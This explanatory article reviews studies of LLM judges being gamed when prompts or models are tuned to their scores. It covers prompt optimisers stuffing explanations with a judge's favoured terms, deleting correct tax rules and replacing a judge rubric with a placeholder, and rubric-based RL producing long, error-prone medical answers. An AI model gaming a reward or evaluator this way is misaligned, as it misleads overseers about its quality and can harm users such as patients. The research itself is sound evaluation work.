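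Removing the question helped much less on NaturalReasoning, whose reference answers are often long and need interpretation. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge may need the question there to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They measured only false acceptances, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers a judge would reject without the question.

Having the judge do more reasoning doesn't reliably reduce its errors. When Zhao and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and took a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5 72B's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

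For questions with short answers, ordinary software can check each response before the judge sees it. It can reject any response that lacks a final answer in a fixed place, and pass only that answer to the judge. A response consisting only of a colon would then fail automatically, and a strict length limit would leave little room to imitate a template.

An open-ended task such as the Hawaii blog post offers much less protection. Without a reference answer, the judge has to read the whole post and answer a very broad question, "Which post is better?" A rubric can narrow the question for some requirements, and software can check whether every sentence starts with the letter A. But deciding whether the post is engaging still requires judging the text as a whole.

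## What happens when a prompt is tuned to a judge's score?

Developers who tune a system prompt to a judge's score usually work in a loop. They change the instructions, have the judge score the new answers, and repeat from the best-scoring prompt. The edits are ordinary instructions, such as "cite the relevant rule", rather than tricks such as fake comparisons or empty answers. But developers keep any instruction that raises the score, whether it improves the answers or only makes them look more like the ones the judge rewards.

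### How an automatic optimiser runs the loop

Prompt optimisers do the same thing without a person. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that works as follows:

1. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few training tasks.
2. A scoring function returns a number for each answer, along with written feedback, which can include the rubric items that the answer failed.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answers, the scores and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
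4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
5. It scores each surviving prompt on a separate validation set. The next round starts from one of the prompts that did best on at least one validation task.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

The written feedback makes the search efficient. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. But when a judge supplies the feedback, the model that rewrites the prompt also gets a description of what the judge scores highly.

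Tuning a prompt to a judge's score can game the benchmark without any intent to cheat. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that an optimiser can exploit a judge's weakness without any information about it, just by keeping whatever scores highest.

### How much of a selected gain is real?

Suppose the candidates' true quality and the judge's bias towards them are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.75. If the score is their sum, with no noise, it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ and correlates with quality at $1/1.25 = 0.8$, which would look very good in a validation study.

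The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.1 points above average. Its expected quality, given its score $J$ above average, is

$$E[q \mid J] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.75^2}\,J = 0.64\,J$$

or about 2.0 points above average. The other 1.1 points are bias. The developer has found a much better candidate, but the score exaggerates the improvement by more than half. Searching 10,000 candidates would raise the winner's score to about 4.8 and its quality to about 3.1, so quality keeps rising as the search gets larger.

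Quality falls only if bias has heavier tails than quality or trades off against it. If bias has heavier tails, the winner of a very large search wins because of its extreme bias, and its quality drifts back towards the average. The winner's quality falls below average only if candidates with extreme bias are also worse than the rest. When quality and bias are normally distributed but correlated, selection lowers quality only if each extra point of quality comes with a loss of more than one point of bias.

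Wahi gives a small numerical example of a harmful trade-off. A model produces five kinds of output, and the judge overrates the two rarest:

| Share of outputs | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs gives these averages:

| Outputs to choose from | Judge's score | True quality |
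|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When the judge picks from 100 outputs, its top-scoring output is slightly worse on average than one picked at random. Yet this judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.93 on ordinary outputs, compared with 0.8 for the judge in the normal example, which kept selecting better candidates. The two rarest outputs determine the result of a large search but barely affect the correlation.

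The same arithmetic applies to prompts, but a prompt's score is averaged over many tasks, so quirks of single answers mostly cancel out and the bias from general habits remains.

### Luck on a small validation set

A prompt can also score highest by chance on the tasks used to choose it. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to tune the two system prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report with a wrong answer scored zero. Otherwise, its score depended on its citations, and LLM judges decided whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. GEPA had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the researchers tested the tuned prompts on 500 tasks about topics in neither set.

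The score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks, from 0.672 to 0.874, but by only 0.079 on the test tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the larger gain on validation, although nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers to training questions. Those answers didn't increase the reward even on the questions they came from, and they couldn't have helped much on the validation tasks, which covered different topics.

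Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Their 95% interval for the test gain, 0.051 to 0.107, implies that the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks. An average over 24 tasks would then have a standard error of about 0.065. GEPA produced six new prompts. If they were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest-scoring one would overstate its gain by about 0.08, or two thirds of the gap. Chance could account for the rest.

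The judge's noise may matter less than the small number of tasks. In another experiment, scoring every answer three times during tuning didn't improve the results on new topics. The kind of feedback mattered more, because when GEPA received one overall number instead of separate feedback on each part of the score, the tuned prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompt. However, each setting had only two runs.

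The gain of 0.079 on new topics can't be due to memorisation or lucky selection, but it could still reflect the judges' biases. Lumer and colleagues report that the gain persisted under a judge from another model family, and that a prompt they wrote by hand from GEPA's general rules reproduced most of it.

### A prompt full of the judge's favourite words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a clearer case of gaming, from several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In the compliance checks, an agent read a contract clause, decided whether it broke the rules, quoted the offending text and explained the problem. Software compared the decision and quotation with a human reviewer's, and an LLM judge decided whether the explanation matched the reviewer's written reason.

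In the loop, one model diagnosed the failures, another drafted a change to the agent's prompt, and a third reviewed the draft. A coordinating agent applied approved changes and kept them only if the pass rate on the training cases didn't fall.

The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of these terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in identifying problems didn't change, so Wahi counts the entire gain as gaming. Nothing in the history of edits had pointed the optimiser towards the judge's vocabulary, and the change broke no rules. BITE's learned style edits exploit the same kind of weakness one answer at a time.

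But precision measures whether the agent finds the right problems, not how well it explains them, so it can't show whether the explanations improved. Some of the original failures were also the judge's mistakes. In one case, it rejected a valid explanation because a standard phrase was missing. The added vocabulary may have led the judge to pass valid explanations it would otherwise have rejected. The judge's score would still be worthless as a measure, since the same passage would presumably help bad explanations pass too, but the agent's original explanations may have been better than 23.1% suggested.

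The percentages are also hard to interpret. The suites that score explanations have between 9 and 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% can only come from 10 or 15 cases. The two figures must therefore come from different sets of cases, or from several suites combined. All the models are from one family, and each pass rate is from a single run.

In two other incidents from the same project, the optimiser exploited errors unrelated to the judge's preferences. In the first, a faulty data-loading program had marked some clauses as acceptable when reviewers had said they weren't. The optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match those labels, which made the agent worse at its job. The second occurred in an early version of a loop that tuned a judge, when the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The software filled in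 a 3 whenever it couldn't read a rating. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt as the best one.

Wahi's best evidence of a real gain comes from a contract suite with 100 cases. Tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The second gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. An LLM judge also decided whether each answer met its written requirement in both sets, so tuning that only exploited the judge's biases would have raised both pass rates.

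### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi also tried rewriting a judge's prompt. This judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and each round measured how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for server memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
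| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for interface memory leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting rubrics helps only up to a point, while making the judge give its reasons first works. The final judge still disagreed with 26 of the 54 reference ratings, so calibration didn't solve the problem. That judge improved on the original by only three repositories, in single runs, which is weak evidence for preferring one kind of change to another.

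Senior engineers rated only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to match the engineers rated the other 39. The final prompt matched the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 repositories used to tune it (80%), which leaves 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the difference to overfitting, but the switch from human to model ratings could also have contributed. The experiment tested the code-quality judge, so it doesn't show whether a better rubric would have stopped the compliance agent's vocabulary trick.

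### Moving a tuned prompt to another judge

If a prompt fits only one judge's quirks, its gain in score should shrink under another judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, using LEXam, a benchmark of open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. They tuned prompts for four models with ProTeGi, an optimiser that has a language model criticise weak answers and edit the prompt accordingly. They used 60 questions for the criticism, 240 for choosing prompts and 2,541 for the final test.

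One set of prompts used scores and feedback from Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, and another used DeepSeek-V3, a strict one. The table shows how many points each tuned prompt gained over LEXam's original prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model answering | Tuned to lenient, lenient judge | Tuned to lenient, strict judge | Tuned to strict, strict judge | Tuned to strict, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
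| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Prompts tuned to the lenient judge scored higher than prompts tuned to the strict judge for all four models when the lenient judge scored both sets, and for three of the four when the strict judge did. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge also gained more when scored by the other judge, for all four models. That comparison is less fair because the judges' scales differ and the strict judge's lower starting scores left more room to improve.

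Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback was mostly about things that answers shouldn't have included, which led to narrow prohibitions and rules about individual statutes. The lenient judge's feedback was mostly about omissions, which led to general plans for analysing a legal problem. This explanation seems plausible, but the two judges differ in many ways besides leniency, and the researchers ran each optimisation with only one random seed. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support their advice to tune prompts with lenient judges.

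The transfer may occur because the new prompts produce better legal answers or because they produce features that both judges overrate. Elganayni and colleagues examined the ten questions with the largest gains and found that the new answers were more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the original prompt's restrictive wording had kept the model from reaching the right answer, so at least some of the improvement seems real. But all ten new answers were longer, and the judges sometimes noted the wordiness without deducting points for it. No independent lawyers graded the answers. The ten largest gains are also a poor basis for estimating the typical gain, since they could include the answers that benefited most from real improvement, bias or luck.

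Tuning a prompt to the lower of the two judges' scores didn't work well. When Elganayni and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B answering, the combined score rose by only 0.79 points. The lenient judge's score rose by 0.99, and the strict judge's fell by 0.78. The prompt tuned to the lenient judge alone had raised both judges' scores by at least 3.5 points, so the search missed a kind of prompt that would have raised both. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' conflicting feedback.

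### A gain that held under other judges

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that tuning to a judge can improve answers. Its optimiser, PDO, compares prompts in duels, in which two prompts produce answers to the same question and a judge picks the better answer. PDO uses its limited number of duels on prompts that could still turn out to be the best, and periodically writes new versions of the leading prompt. It returns the prompt that beats the most other prompts.

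On MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing users, the same Llama 3.3 model judged the duels and gave the final scores, so PDO could have won by fitting Llama's taste. To check this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO, an earlier optimiser that also relies on an LLM judge. Judges from other model families then scored the stored answers to one type of question, from 1 to 5:

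| Judge | PDO | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO stayed ahead of SPO under every judge. These judges also had human-written reference answers, which left less room for their own preferences to affect the scores. But SPO's prompts had been tuned by a similar search, so the comparison can't show how much either optimiser improved on an untuned prompt, or how far both exploited the same preference.

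Wu and colleagues also had ten graduate students compare PDO's and SPO's answers to 20 questions without knowing which was which. The questions were all chosen because Llama had scored the two answers differently. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher, which supports Llama's verdicts on those questions. The figure doesn't show how often the students preferred PDO, because it also counts cases where they and Llama both favoured SPO. The comparison is a useful check on the judge, but 20 questions is a small sample.

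The strongest evidence comes from 16 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, where answers were scored against known correct ones. PDO chose prompts without using those correct answers. Accuracy rose on 14 of the 16 tasks and fell by up to three points on the other two. On Web of Lies, which asks whether the last person in a chain of accusations is telling the truth, it rose from 76.6% with no added instructions to 94.2%. A prompt can't get these gains just by raising the judge's score, because the judge has no part in measuring accuracy.

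The judge limited what the search could find. On a task about geometric shapes, when two prompts gave different answers, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. The prompt that PDO selected reached 59.8% accuracy, while using known answers to choose among the same candidates would have given 71.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 87% of the time, and PDO found better prompts with it as the judge.

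### Telling a better prompt from a better-fitted one

Wahi notes that new tasks and new judges test different things. Like new votes on the Arena, new tasks scored by the same judge correct for luck but not for taste. They can also expose memorised cases. A second judge can expose only the tastes it doesn't share with the first.

In the selection example, a second judge can miss some or all of the first judge's overrating. If its bias is the same size as the first judge's but independent, it will score the winning candidate about 2.0 points above average, which is the candidate's true advantage. If the judges share half the variance in their biases, the second judge will score it about 2.6 points above average. The fall from 3.1 to 2.6 is only about half of the overrating. If the judges' biases are identical, the score won't fall. When the judges' scales match, the fall is therefore a rough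 minimum for the bias in the original gain, and some of the remaining gain may also be bias.

A measure that doesn't depend on any judge's preferences, such as accuracy on Web of Lies, is better evidence. But it has to measure the same quality as the judge, which precision did not do for the compliance agent's explanations. For open-ended tasks, the nearest equivalent is to have people compare answers from the old and new prompts, without knowing which is which, on tasks the optimiser never used. If people really prefer the new prompt's answers 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Picking the tasks at random also matters, because choosing those with large score gains tends to exaggerate the improvement.

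Comparing a tuned prompt with a simple one can help explain a gain in score. In the legal study, researchers could add only a request for more detail to LEXam's original prompt. If that raised the judges' scores as much as the tuned prompts did, the tuned prompts' analytical plans probably contributed little to the gain. For the compliance agent, they could delete the fixed opening from the finished explanations and have the judge score them again. If most of the explanations that had passed now failed, they had passed because of the opening, and a human reviewer could then check how many deserved to pass without it.

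## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's score?

Training a model on a judge's score can produce habits that nobody would have thought to write into a prompt. When software can't check the answer to a task, many developers now base the reward on a rubric, a method called rubric-based reinforcement learning.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each training prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria. The training judge, which is the LLM judge whose score serves as the reward, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each one. Criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should do, and criteria with negative weights describe things it should avoid. A common formula for the reward is

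$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Here is an invented rubric for a parent who asks about an eight-week-old baby with a fever, with verdicts on two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help at once | +10 | Yes | No |
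| Explains how to take the temperature | +4 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of dehydration | +3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | No | No |

The weights add up to 25, ignoring their signs. Answer A earns 10 points for the urgent advice and 5 for not recommending aspirin, so its reward is 15/25, or 0.60. Answer B earns 4 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 15 points, so its reward is also 0.60, even though it leaves out the most important advice.

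During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and the procedure favours those with above-average rewards. The model therefore learns any habit that reliably raises an answer's reward above the others'.

### Rising reward, falling quality

This problem is older than rubric rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against reward models and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The score used in training kept rising, while the stronger model's score peaked and then fell.

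*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a similar experiment with recent judges. Researchers at Meta and Yale taught small Qwen3 models to imitate the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and then trained other models on these judges' scores. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the models trained on them eventually got the highest possible score from them, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same models fell. With larger judges, the fall happened later.

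Testing the judges on ordinary answers did not reveal this problem. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, and 0.90 when it also had rubrics, yet training against either version led to reward hacking.

### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the increase in a model's rubric reward a stronger set of judges would accept. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a machine-written collection. GPT-4o-mini was the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the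 same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training.

Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. They tested the model every 25 steps on 300 prompts that it hadn't trained on. At test $t$,

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums cover every criterion of every prompt. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but didn't at the previous test, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

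The table compares the two judges' errors before training with the exploitation rates during it:

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
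| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about a tenth of all medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel rejected almost two thirds of the criteria the judge newly credited. The rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

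A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that a model is exploiting the judge's errors more. Suppose the judge newly credits 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly in one test, then 20 correctly and 40 wrongly in a later one. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvements have become rarer. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so undeserved credit was growing too.

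Judged by the panel, some of the model's improvement was real. When the model was trained with the weak judge in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave similar results with GPT-4.1 as the grader. With the weak judge used for training, the model's score on a sample of 1,000 conversations rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of the gain, although the figure in the paper's text is a quarter. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 0.319, and it stayed close to that level.

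### Three ways the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error, each of which accounted for roughly a third. The examples here are invented:

- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion. The criterion requires advice to rest a sprained ankle and keep it raised, and the answer mentions only rest.
- It infers something that the answer doesn't state. The criterion requires a warning not to drive after taking a medicine, and the answer says only that the medicine causes drowsiness.
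- It matches the topic instead of the claim. The criterion requires a statement that the second vaccine dose is due after six months, and the answer says that following the vaccine schedule is important.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics. The way they sorted the errors may have contributed to the similarity. They told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only each error's logical structure, and a smaller model then chose the category. Such descriptions would tend to look alike across medicine and science.

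The errors still suggest how to write better criteria. Splitting the ankle criterion in two would prevent the judge from accepting an answer that meets only half of it. But it wouldn't help with anything the rubric leaves out.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

For the second finding, the three panel models compared answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with answers from the original model. They first checked the answers against the rubric, then rated each one without it, from 1 to 7, on five qualities and overall.

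With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the two verdicts contradicted each other in this direction 304 times. These are the average ratings without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
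| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on an answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing facts that a good answer should include is easy, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria for avoiding errors and bad content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

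Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt across training and found that answers meeting more content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but false claims did not make up a larger share of the total. A patient could still be worse off with ten errors in a long answer than with four in a short one.

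The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A simple explanation is that answers to HealthBench's prompts grew by two thirds, while answers to the other medical prompts nearly tripled in length. The paper links the smaller fall to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which content criteria have 76% of the weight. Those rubrics can't explain it, because the model never trained on them and the judges didn't see them when giving the overall rating.

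### If neither verdict is human

No doctor compared the two models' answers, so the reversal shows only that the same three judges reached opposite conclusions under different instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, but only on individual criteria, using different rubrics and answers from older models. In medicine, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The panel is therefore not clearly better than the strong judge at matching the experts, and some of the strong judge's exploitation rate may come from the panel's mistakes. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is more reliable than either judge's exact rate.

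The comparison without the rubric also had criteria. Its prompt told judges to mark down padding, count false claims and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These instructions are reasonable, but the training rubrics mostly didn't cover these things, so the two verdicts were likely to differ. Some patients might also prefer a complete answer to a concise one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing two sets of criteria on the same benchmark. It trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, and the model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of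 the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One of them was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in a long text.

Physicians chose what to check in this case, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still did the checking. The researchers also had two judges compare answers without any rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
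|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions, which is a strong reason not to rely on a single rubric-free judge. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. Training may have improved its writing, or both judges may favor the habits it learned, and only human readers could tell which. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by planting biases in judges and then training models against those judges. For biases that nobody planted, the evidence of harm is strongest in medicine, where different judges and physician-written criteria lead to the same conclusion.

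### Is the adding-up to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the weighted sum caused the reversal, rather than incomplete rubrics. The sum lets an answer make up for missing the crucial advice by meeting several easy criteria, as answer B did in the invented rubric. In an experiment on 300 of the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

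The researchers then grouped the criteria without changing them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The model trained with this reward scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. Having the judge give one score for the whole list worked about as well (36.7). Limiting the length of answers barely helped (27.1), so length alone can't explain the damage.

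How criteria are combined clearly matters, but the best of these changes recovered less than two fifths of the 28 points lost. Missing criteria probably account for some of the rest. In the experiment on untrained answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test barely lowered the reward because no criterion forbade it, which is the kind of omission that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The researchers then added a condition to each group that cancelled the group's credit if an answer had a failure such as delaying urgent care. With this change, the unnecessary test did incur a penalty. Even so, the model trained with this full method scored 36.8, far below the untrained model's 54.1.

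### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training near the peak. The training judge's score doesn't show where the peak is, since it was still rising at or near the end of every run that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Repeated grading by a panel would find the peak but is expensive. The researchers propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses the trained model's own probabilities and needs no judge.

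The researchers put the rubric in the model's system prompt and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric and without it. For prompt $x$, rubric $C$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the gap is the average of

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}$$

The gap in log-probability is normally negative because the model could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.50 = -0.22$. A gap closer to zero means that the model's writing without the rubric has become more like its writing with it.

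This is a useful target because the original model was already good at following a rubric it could see. Its medical answers got a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. During training under the weak judge, its reward without the rubric never rose above 0.38.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again late in training, while the training judge's score kept rising. But stopping on time helped only slightly. In medical runs with three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most about 0.1 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 points for stopping where the training judge's score was highest. The gap would be more useful as a stopping signal in a longer run with a steeper decline.

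The gap also can't reveal that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how well the model has learned that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. Stopping early may not help when the rubric is incomplete. In a repeat of the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so there was no useful peak to stop at.

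### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the reward harder to exploit by removing a random share of its criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. This is meant to stop a template that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" from earning credit for it at every step.

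The mathematics shows that this changes the incentive less than it might seem. Let $\delta_k$ be the judge's verdict on an answer for criterion $k$ minus the average verdict for all the answers to that prompt. The answer's total advantage, before rescaling, is $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion disappears with probability $f$, the advantage has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

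The mean shrinks by the same factor for every answer, so on average the method rewards the same habits as before, and only the noise differs. If one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six, hiding each criterion independently with a probability of one half leaves both with an average lead of 3 points. The standard deviation is 3 for the first and about 1.2 for the second, so a lead that depends on one criterion gives a less steady signal. Yang and colleagues describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the method offers less protection against a template that satisfies many criteria at once.

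Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's scores, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is an average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
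|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria hidden, the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. The peaks were similar either way, so a developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain little from hiding criteria.

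The evidence is better for science than for medicine. On ResearchQA, scores late in training rose with both settings at all three model sizes. The medical gains were at most 3 points, and nearly every setting had only one run. The largest medical gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.2 on HealthBench-Hard with no criteria hidden and 26.2 with half of them hidden, but a second run with half hidden scored 23.1.

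A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, hiding them independently hides both 25% of the time, while hiding them as a block hides both 50% of the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent hiding. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower in another pair of runs.

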